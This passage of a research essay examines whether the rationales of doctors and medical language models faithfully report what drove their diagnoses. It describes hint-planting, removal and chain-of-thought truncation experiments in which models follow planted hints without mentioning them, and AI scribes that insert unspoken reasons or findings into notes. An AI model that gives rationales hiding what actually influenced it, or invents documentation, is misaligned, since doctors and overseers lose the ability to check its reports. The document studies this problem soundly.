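If so, two reviewers who know the definitions should find the same biases in the same case. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues tested this with 37 physicians in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017). According to a US government summary, all were members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were presumably more interested in diagnostic error than most doctors. Each read eight ambiguous cases and picked out biases from a list. They reported an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied the diagnosis was wrong, and 1.75 when it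 implied it was right.

The physicians also disagreed about which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (complete agreement), and the figures for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. If one of these physicians had found anchoring in the embolism case, that would hardly have helped predict whether another would.

Croskerry's side can reply that a wrong diagnosis is at least weak evidence of faulty thinking, so it makes some sense to suspect more biases after one. But that can't explain why the physicians disagreed about which biases they saw. Croskerry's side can also point out that the physicians had only a written case, whereas Croskerry and Campbell could question the doctor herself. This is a real difference, and no one appears to have measured how well two reviewers agree after separate interviews. But by the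 time of the interview, the doctor too knows that she was wrong. She has to answer the kind of "why" question that Ericsson and Simon distrusted, from someone who expects to find biases.

Croskerry and Campbell reply that hindsight is not the same as hindsight bias, and that people can learn from the past if they assess it objectively. They add that reflection may make a doctor aware of processes that were unconscious at the time. Both claims are reasonable, but neither gives a reviewer a way to tell an accurate reflection from a convincing one. Croskerry and Campbell also report that the doctors appreciated the process and were more forgiving of themselves after "having their unconscious biases revealed to them". This is good for the doctors, but it shows only that they found the reviewer's account plausible, and people in the choice blindness experiments readily explained choices they had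 never made.

All 30 cases were errors, so nobody knows how many biases the same reviewers would have found in 30 correct diagnoses. If they had found three per case, about half of the 168 biases would be the kind that occur whether or not the doctor is right. A better test would mix errors with correct diagnoses, hide the outcomes, and have two reviewers examine each case separately.

A reviewer can still establish a good deal about an error. The staff rota can provide evidence of fatigue, which Croskerry and Campbell noted in seven cases, and the chart records when a doctor ordered a test. Gaps in knowledge are fairly easy to check. One of the five gaps concerned a trainee who seemed not to know that a patient with a normal chest X-ray can still have a pulmonary embolism. A reviewer could ask him what a normal X-ray rules out, but no such question would settle whether he had anchored on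 another diagnosis. On that point the reviewer is mostly composing a second account after the fact, which may be no more faithful than the doctor's own.

### Written to teach and to justify

One could object that this criticizes write-ups for not doing something their writers never attempted. An expert at a conference is there to teach, and her students would learn little from a transcript of every idea she had. A doctor writes a note to tell the next doctor what she suspects and why it is reasonable to act on it.

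The explanations doctors give when they change a diagnosis support this objection. For *Explanation Strategies for Trustworthy AI Diagnostic Systems*, Alam and Mueller (2021) interviewed seven physicians about such cases and identified 52 explanations they had given patients. The physicians adapted these to the patient's education, culture and state of mind. Early on, they often mentioned other possibilities so that a later change would be easier to accept, though several tried to keep patients from dwelling on the worst ones. When a diagnosis failed, they sometimes explained what would have happened if they had taken another course.

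The doctors also often used everything known by then to build what Alam and Mueller call "a completely logical argument" for why they now favoured this diagnosis, why they had rejected others, and what they would do if it also proved wrong. Such an argument can include a scan that the doctor ordered only because she already suspected a clot. The patient wants to know what is wrong with him and has little use for a history of his doctor's thoughts, so she isn't deceiving anyone.

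Doctors who argue in this way are justifying a diagnosis, as Swati justified her choice of stockings, rather than confabulating. But a justification doesn't help people who need to know what the doctor was thinking. One hospitalist whom Yin and colleagues interviewed cared less about the final answer than about whether "I got there for the right reason", and was trying to find out from records that hospitals keep for treating patients. Developers of medical AI have a similar problem when they use write-ups as examples of how doctors reason.

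### AI that writes in the same genres

Buckley and colleagues built Dr. CaBot, an AI system that imitates the expert at a clinicopathological conference. It is named after Richard Cabot, who introduced the conferences to the journal. Given a new case, CaBot finds two similar ones in the archive, gives a language model the experts' discussions of them, and instructs it to reproduce their style. The model can search a library of 1.6 million medical abstracts up to 25 times before it writes its own discussion. CaBot then turns the discussion into slides and a spoken script.

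The researchers told the model to include words like "uh" and "um" so that CaBot's narration would seem human. A person who says "um" may be searching for her next idea, but CaBot finishes its discussion before the script is written, so its hesitations don't reflect any such search.

Five physicians read 31 pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and tried to tell which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, while random guessing would have given about 31. CaBot's discussions evidently matched their idea of written human reasoning better than the experts' did. One physician credited CaBot with "human speech patterns" and the real expert with "AI speech patterns". The physicians also rated CaBot higher for overall quality, justifications, citations and how well it engaged learners.

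Buckley and colleagues say they designed CaBot "to emulate the actual reasoning process of an expert diagnostician". Their experiment shows that it can emulate the published form of that reasoning, which they call idealised. CaBot's diagnoses may still be right and its arguments sound. Given the referral letters of 72 patients with rare, long-undiagnosed illnesses, it ranked the confirmed or leading suspected diagnosis first for 35. In a subset of 26 whose letters didn't mention that diagnosis, it did so for six.

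Other models may have learned the same style in training. Developers don't disclose exactly which texts they use, and Buckley and colleagues think some of the conferences may be among them. A model trained on thousands of tidy arguments from findings to diagnosis can write another one, however it arrived at its answer. So the form of its rationale is no evidence that it reasoned in that order, just as the four-part note is no evidence that the doctor did.

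AI also drafts notes for doctors. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and writes the note, which the doctor is supposed to check. The note may give reasons that nobody actually had. In the embolism case, the doctor would be unlikely to tell the man that he looks like last week's patient. She might say only that she wants a scan of his lungs, and the recording would then contain no reason for the scan. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) lists such unspoken reasoning among the causes of incomplete notes. In its audit of AI-drafted notes from 3,000 primary-care visits, about a third of the missing facts, such as drug doses, were available only in the patient's record.

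A scribe can leave such a gap or fill it with something plausible. *One note in three* (2026), which examined three scribes already in use, gives examples of both. One note contained no diagnosis, although the doctor had told the patient that the working diagnosis was gastroenteritis. Another reported disturbed sleep, which nobody had mentioned in the consultation. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 comments from 279 physicians who used a scribe. Some physicians described invented or distorted diagnoses and examination findings, or complained of a "lack of appropriate clinical reasoning". Others found the notes accurate and said they needed little editing. Such comments can't show how common the errors are.

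Developers know about the temptation to fill gaps. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), the instructions to the model forbid stock phrases about follow-up visits or referrals unless the doctor and patient discussed them, and count text that "sounds clinically plausible but was not actually discussed" as fabrication.

A doctor reviewing a draft of her notes can easily catch an invented follow-up visit, because she knows whether she arranged one, but she may miss an invented reason for a diagnosis. If the draft says she suspected an embolism because of a fast pulse and a swollen calf, she will see that both findings are correct and support the diagnosis, and she may well sign it even if she had other reasons. She might even come to remember the draft's reasons as her own. Researchers could test this by giving doctors drafts of their own notes with some of the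 reasons changed, and counting how many they correct.

Other models may then read the note. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies what happens when a model has to rely on another model's notes, and those notes contain padding or overstated diagnoses. One of its prompts instructs the model that summarises a chart to add no causal explanations and to keep every "possible" and "cannot be excluded". This is a sensible precaution against new errors, but a model that follows it will copy a false reason already in the chart.

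The recordings could be more informative than the notes scribes make from them. A timestamped transcript would address part of the hospitalist's complaint, since a reader could check whether the doctor asked about the patient's leg before she first mentioned embolism. But it would still contain only what she said aloud, and using it would require hospitals to keep recordings of private conversations.

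## Whether AI's medical rationales report what drove the answer

Early medical AI systems could report their reasoning faithfully because they stored it as rules that people could read. One of the first was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. When MYCIN prompted a doctor to enter whether a patient's defences against infection were weakened, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule the program was trying to apply. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, this feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes the printed rules as an accurate account of part of the program's reasoning.

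But a rule can be faithful and still explain little. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. Clancey (1983) pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule omits the reason. The drug builds up in growing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth. A doctor who asked why MYCIN had rejected tetracycline would get a faithful explanation but no justification for the rule. When asked to justify rules they believed and followed, doctors very often couldn't either.

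It isn't clear that doctors found the printed rules unhelpful. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 things they might demand of a system that gives medical advice. The physicians rated the ability to explain its advice highest and simulating physicians' thinking seventh. Darlington's 2008 review, *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, reports that experts tend to prefer a record of the rules, while trainees also use explanations that justify the rules.

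Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that such a record suits the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. They wanted the explanation to reorganise the system's reasoning and add other knowledge of the subject, and treated writing it afterwards as a separate problem. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, compared this to how human experts explain their solutions. Experts remember only part of how they solved a problem, so they combine those memories with other knowledge, such as textbook information. Wick thought this freedom might be one reason their explanations are so good. A system's explanation could even present a different method if the real one was too complicated for the user. Wick and Thompson deliberately gave up some faithfulness to make explanations more like those people give.

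A language model has no list of readable rules that it could print, so researchers have to test whether its rationale is faithful by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model leaves anything important out of its reasons for suspecting an embolism. She can plant an influence of her own:

1. She gives the model a case with a list of possible diagnoses, and it chooses pneumonia.
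2. She gives it the same case with an extra sentence, such as "A senior colleague thinks this is an embolism", and it chooses embolism.
3. She repeats both versions several times to make sure that the change wasn't chance.
4. She checks whether the rationale mentions the colleague. If it cites only the pulse and the calf, it omits what made the difference.

In experiments of this kind in 2023, Turpin and co-authors could steer models' answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned (recounted in Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*). In 2025 Chen and co-authors at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used six types of hint, including one that appeals to an expert's opinion and another that supposedly comes from unauthorised access to the answer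 key. The rate at which models mentioned the hint was often below 20%, according to Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. *Lie to Me* (2026) adapted the six types for its own tests, but warns that its more explicit wording may make models follow and mention the hints more often, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

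In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without a hint such as "The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

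A patient's chart may contain a mistaken diagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note until it looks like established history. With such errors in mind, Linzmayer and Elhadad added misleading sentences to 8,627 medical questions. Some sentences made a false clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and others asserted that the wrong answer was right. All three models they tested followed the assertions more often. GPT-5.4, for example, chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% of the time after a false claim. It largely ignored assertions that came from the patient.

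For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence. The models mentioned it in 81% to 98% of their chains of thought, but in 7% to 90% of their responses to the user, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The table shows what happened when the response didn't mention it.

| Model | Added sentence | Responses that did not mention it | Share of those responses that gave the wrong answer it supported |
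|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | False clinical claim | 10% | 9% |
| R1-14B | Bare assertion | 73% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | False clinical claim | 54% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | False clinical claim | 52% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 87% | 61% |

When GPT-5.4 didn't mention a false clinical claim, it had nearly always rejected the claim, so the omission did little harm. But about 53% of its responses to bare assertions gave the wrong answer without mentioning the sentence that supported it. This figure is the product of the two percentages in the last row.

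The companies behind the leading models withhold the full chain of thought, so a doctor can usually read only the response. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model look for answers that the added sentences had corrupted. When it could read an open model's chain of thought and had guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers. When it could read only the responses, it caught at most 32%.

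A hint test can show that a rationale leaves out something that changed the answer, but not that the rationale is otherwise faithful, since the test covers only the influence that the researcher planted. A model may also mention a hint in order to reject it, so mentioning a hint isn't the same as admitting its influence. And if the model ignores the hint, the rationale has no influence to leave out. Afolabi and colleagues gave the three models examples in which the correct answer was always B, a trick that had swayed earlier models. The three models then wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, so the trick revealed nothing about their rationales.

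### Removing a cited finding

Researchers can also test the reasons a model gives unprompted. If it suggests an embolism and cites the patient's swollen calf, they can delete that finding from the case and ask again. If the model still suggests an embolism, the swollen calf wasn't necessary for that answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 licensing-exam questions. Two of the models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B, specialise in medicine. The others were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. None is among the strongest models of 2026. Each model answered the full question and cited five clinical concepts as important to its answer. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed.

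One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and asks what doctors are most likely to find next. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, saying the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It gave the same answer when the researchers removed the jaw and palate details from the question, so they classed "congenital dysmorphic features" as a rationalisation. The answer changed when they removed the heart defect. They counted three of the five concepts as causal, for a score of 0.60.

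That score was unusually high. Over all the models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts counted as causal, ranging from 13% for MiniMax to 33% for DeepSeek. The share also varied with the type of concept:

| Type of concept | Share that counted as causal |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | 19.2% |
| Pathology | 21.2% |
| Diagnostic | 26.1% |
| Treatment | 31.1% |
| Anatomy | 31.8% |

Bolla and colleagues advise doctors to be especially careful when a model's explanation relies on symptoms, but the evidence for this advice is thin. It comes from 156 symptom concepts and 170 anatomical concepts, out of up to 4,500 concepts that the models cited. About 30 of the symptom concepts were causal, compared with about 54 of the anatomical ones. They also sorted concepts into types with automatic rules, which they say may have misclassified some of the longer ones.

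### Right answers that seemed less faithful

Bolla and colleagues found that models' reasons did worse on the removal test when the answers were right. The share of causal concepts was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. This share also tended to be lower when a model answered more consistently over ten repeats of the question (correlation −0.47).

They suspect that models learn shortcuts. A model might recognise a familiar kind of question, answer it correctly every time, and then cite whatever findings usually go with the answer. The doctor who recognised an embolism from a patient's face and posture did something similar. But the same results could appear even if every rationale were faithful, for two reasons.

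Removing one finding at a time can mislead, because an easy case often contains more evidence than the answer needs. The man in the embolism case has a Wells score of 7.5, and any score above 4 means that an embolism is likely. Without his fast pulse he would score 6, and without his swollen calf he would score 4.5. A program that only adds up the Wells score, and truthfully cites the pulse and the calf, would still call an embolism likely after either removal, so the test would class both findings as rationalisations. Its answer would change only if the researchers removed both, leaving him with 3 points. Jiang and colleagues make the same criticism of removing one step of reasoning at a time, which can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats what the others contain.

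Redundancy would explain why correct and consistent answers did badly, since models tend to answer easy questions correctly and consistently. On the easiest questions, 3.5% of MiniMax's cited concepts counted as causal, compared with 38% on the hardest.

The other reason is chance. When Bolla and colleagues repeated the questions, they used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer seven times in ten. If all its other answers are the same, the probability that two attempts will disagree is:

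1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42

If the model's other answers vary, two runs are even more likely to differ. When a model gives its most common answer 95% of the time, two runs will differ only about 10% of the time. If the removal test used the same setting, inconsistent answers would therefore seem to have more causal reasons even if the researchers removed nothing. Wrong answers would too, because models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong.

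Bolla and colleagues could have measured this by asking the unchanged question again, but they don't describe such a control. When they reworded the question about the newborn without changing the clinical details, GPT-4o-mini's answer changed in one of three versions, which suggests that they needed that control. And two of the concepts they counted as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it's unclear what they removed.

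They also warn against trusting an answer because several models agree on it. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. However, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, only 3% to 14% of its cited concepts matched from one attempt to the next. The low overlap between models may therefore be due more to variation in how they name the same findings than to differences in how they reason.

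So the paper doesn't establish that correct answers come with less faithful reasons. Its claim that accuracy doesn't guarantee faithfulness is correct, but Afolabi and colleagues' hints are better evidence for it. When a hint pointed to the correct answer, the three models' accuracy rose from 86–92% to at least 99%, yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint.

Replacing a finding is often a better test than deleting it. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, which has 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. If a model cites that detail as its reason but gives the same diagnosis for both cases, the other findings can't justify the unchanged answer, as they might if the detail had only been deleted.

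### Changing the written reasoning

A third approach is to insert mistakes into the chain of thought, such as changing "the calf is swollen" to "the calf is normal". If the answer doesn't change, that suggests the model didn't depend on that step. But the original case is still in the model's input, so the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked the model again. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. Overall, removing steps made all three models slightly less accurate, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they consider likely evidence that the models had rationalised. That comparison is misleading because it compares the share of wrong answers that became right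 with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

In a more informative experiment, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had adopted the planted wrong answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each chain at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the planted sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the wrong answer. If the written reasoning had no effect, the model should have returned to its usual answer. When the planted sentence had been a false clinical claim, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the chain. When it had been a bare assertion, the wrong answer reached that probability about 70% of the way through.

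These chains of thought helped to produce the answer, so they weren't simply made up afterwards. They were still unfaithful, because they left out the sentence that had biased them. A doctor's note is unfaithful in the same way if she counted borderline swelling in a calf because she already suspected a clot, and the note doesn't say so.

The experiment used one small model and included no ordinary chains of thought for comparison. Models may settle on an answer late in their reasoning anyway, which could explain some of the late rise after bare assertions.

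### Rationales that help to predict answers

All these tests are designed to detect failures, and some of them stop working as models get better at ignoring hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model's explanation helps anyone predict what it will do next. They gave 18 models short patient profiles, such as that of a man in his forties with flat ST segments on his ECG and normal cholesterol. Each model answered whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then predicted its answer for another patient from the same records who differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

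Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, errors fall from 30% to 21%, and the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Explanations from each of the 18 models improved predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. Three of the seven sets of profiles were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The other four covered topics such as income and moral dilemmas.

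A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. The comparison resembles Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people, whose explanations have to be better than an outsider's guess. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong.

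*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit on average when it tested whether explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, helped other models predict what the Qwen models would do. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves made their explanations more specific and confident, but these were often wrong. They helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. The paper suggests that its result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. That seems plausible, because a decision about a short profile is easy to explain when the details are few, labelled and all in view. The people who chose between homes in the study by Morris and co-authors had the same kind of information, and they also explained their choices well.

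How researchers ask for an explanation can also affect how faithful it is. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. Larger models were better at this, which suggests that they could better identify what their answers depended on. When the models also had to work from a rationale, their edits were closer to what people would have chosen but less likely to change the answer. A hospital that asked for explanations in the style doctors prefer might therefore get ones that were more plausible but less faithful.

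### Doctors and models on one measure

Doctors and models both cite factors that had no measurable effect on their decisions. The GPs in Plymouth said they had used about ten cues, but regression found that only about four affected their decisions. Fewer than a quarter of the concepts that Bolla and colleagues' models cited changed the answer when removed. These figures measure different things, so they can't show whether doctors' or models' explanations are more faithful.

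Regression estimates a cue's average effect over many cases, and the GPs answered on a scale from 0% to 100%, so even a modest effect could show up. A removal test takes a finding out of a single case and registers only whether the answer changes. If a swollen calf regularly raised a doctor's estimate of the probability of an embolism from 70% to 85%, a regression would count it as an influence. A removal test would miss it, because the doctor would diagnose an embolism either way. A finding can also decide one case and still have a low average weight, as with family history that matters only when cholesterol is borderline.

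Educators have scales for rating the reasoning in trainees' notes, and someone could use them to compare notes by doctors and models. Jiang and colleagues describe one, Revised-IDEA, that scores how well a note summarises the case, explains the leading diagnosis and considers alternatives. However, such scales generally rely on the assumption that what people write reflects how they reasoned. The scores would therefore show whether doctors or models write better justifications, but not whose justifications accurately describe how they reached the diagnosis.

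To compare faithfulness, researchers would have to put doctors and models through the same cases. They could do it like this:

1. Fifty doctors and several models each read 120 written cases of breathlessness and estimate the probability of an embolism, from 0% to 100%. The pulse, the calf and other findings vary independently.
2. A random half of the cases contain a planted influence, such as a triage nurse's remark about heart failure.
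3. Another 20 cases are exact repeats, which show how much each participant's estimates vary by chance.
4. After every tenth case, participants write down their reasons. At the end they rate how much each item influenced them, including the nurse's remark.
5. Outside observers, some of them doctors and some of them models, see one participant's cases and estimates but not the explanations, and guess how much each item counted.

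A regression would then estimate how much weight each participant gave each finding and the nurse's remark. Participants would show self-knowledge if their own ratings matched these weights better than the observers' guesses did. The researchers could also count how many of the participants swayed by the remark mentioned it in their written reasons.

For a fair comparison, the researchers should also analyse the same number of cases for doctors and models. A model could judge thousands, which would give precise estimates of how much weight it gives each factor. The estimates for a doctor would be rougher, which would make her self-knowledge look worse than it was. Doctors also remember earlier cases, whereas a model in a new conversation doesn't, so the models should do the task both in one long conversation and in separate ones. Written cases leave out the patient's face and posture, which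 are among the influences doctors are most likely to miss, so doctors might explain themselves better in this study than they do in an emergency department.

The experiments with hints, removals and predictions described here tested only models, and the Plymouth studies tested only doctors. Afolabi and colleagues recruited five physicians to rate the models' answers, not to explain their own diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues describe two studies that tested both doctors and models for other purposes. Brodeur and co-authors compared a model with several hundred physicians on diagnosis, triage and management. McCoy and co-authors used 750 questions to test how much students, doctors and ten models thought a new piece of information should change the likelihood of a diagnosis, and the models chose the most extreme changes too often. Those questions could be adapted to test faithfulness. Participants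 would estimate the probability of an embolism before and after learning about the calf, then say how much the calf had changed their minds. Researchers would compare that answer with the actual change in the estimates.

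## What explanations do to the decisions of those who read them

Even an unfaithful explanation would be worth having if it helped doctors accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary program did this by giving more convincing explanations for its right answers. Real explanations might instead make every answer more convincing. Average accuracy can rise in both cases, because when a system is usually right, people who believe it more will be right more often. Researchers therefore have to count separately how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones.

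### Laypeople judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied how AI explanations affected the decisions of 623 people with no medical training. They looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI system also classified the photographs, getting ten right and two wrong. Some people saw only the system's answer and its confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, similar pictures with the same label, or a written explanation.

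One model classified the photographs, and GPT-4V, a language model, wrote explanations to justify that model's answers, so there was little reason to expect the explanations to be faithful. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed when they had the AI's help.

| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
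| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the confidence score alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, people using an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time would do better without the explanation. The overall differences between the four formats were not statistically significant, but the extra harm from written explanations of wrong answers was significant.

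GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. When the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for a melanoma, for example, GPT-4V correctly pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have it too. Someone without training could see the asymmetry without knowing how much it mattered.

### Family doctors and skin disease

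Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Doctors improved most when the AI gave its answer without an explanation and least when it added a written explanation, though that difference was not significant. Wrong answers from the AI barely reduced their accuracy.

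*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they know, but that for less experienced people it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

This is plausible, but the result for doctors is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of their first choices were wrong, and a doctor who switched from one wrong disease to the AI's wrong disease lost no accuracy. To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave it to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. But the researchers classed anyone who misdiagnosed every case the AI misdiagnosed as deferential, which would include people who would have missed those cases anyway. It would be more informative to know how often doctors gave up their own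 diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

When doctors saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. Their final accuracy was about the same either way. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report on the study, the researchers suggest having people commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Written explanations did benefit doctors in one way, by making their confidence correspond more closely to their accuracy.

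### Heat maps for radiologists and factory workers

Defenders of approximate explanations, such as Hatherley and colleagues, can point to experiments in which heat maps made specialists more accurate. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 US radiologists to decide whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Every radiologist saw an AI system's score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the areas that most affected the score. The radiologists with heat maps had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on those without) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for the others. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the 4.7-point gain came from fewer false alarms.

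Senoner and colleagues expected heat maps to help radiologists both follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Radiologists with heat maps followed right answers more often, 82.1% of the time compared with 72.4% for those without. But they overruled only 50.8% of wrong answers, compared with 57.7% for those without. The second difference may be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. The heat maps seem to have made radiologists trust the system more, which helped because it was usually right.

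The same paper describes an experiment at a Siemens factory, where workers inspected pictures of electronic products for defects. Workers with heat maps followed 98.6% of the AI's right answers, compared with 93.5% for those without, and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones, compared with 86.4%. Every worker also had a picture of a faultless product, so if the heat map highlighted a corner of a circuit board, the worker could compare it with the same corner in the reference picture and see whether a part was missing. Radiologists have no picture of how the same patient's lungs would look without a lesion. The factory task was also easier, so the reference picture may not be the only reason the heat maps helped.

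Other studies of heat maps have had mixed results. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that heat maps can improve people's performance but quite often make no difference or even do harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and co-authors in which advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this.

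### Written reasons for doctors

A written explanation gives a doctor more to examine than a heat map does. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

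| What GPT-4 gave | Radiologists' gain over no AI | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | How often radiologists followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step explanations help radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. They did help compared with the list of five, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step explanations as with little or no explanation. Some of the gain in radiologists' accuracy came from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out the steps. Among cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with step-by-step explanations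 and 89.6% with brief ones, a difference that was not significant. Another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the step-by-step format.

The radiologists don't seem to have judged the diagnosis by its explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not. These results come from few cases, since each format covered the same 20 patients and GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of them.

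In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found more harm from written explanations among less specialised readers. They showed 80 chest X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students who could read X-rays but were not radiologists. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time. When it was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps. Participants still preferred the written explanations and thought the AI was less accurate when it gave heat maps, although the same model had produced all the advice.

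Kayser and colleagues also had radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. For example, an AI could correctly describe a cloudy patch on a lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. Participants did best with both a heat map and a written explanation, provided that correct explanations came with right answers and incorrect ones with wrong answers, which a hospital can't count on.

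*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper from November 2026 with no measurements of its own, offers a theory of why written reasons persuade. It argues that a chain of thought resembles a person working through a problem, which makes the model seem capable of taking over a judgment, and that people will let it do so if they also believe it knows more than they do. The model's answer can then replace their own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. The paper describes a study in children's medicine in which some clinicians who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

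Kayser and colleagues' results fit this theory better than Spitzer and colleagues' do, since the radiologists in Spitzer's study were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. The paper goes too far when it recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all, because a doctor can use those reasons as a list of things to check. But the heat map experiment is consistent with the paper's warning that even faithful explanations may not make people reject wrong answers.

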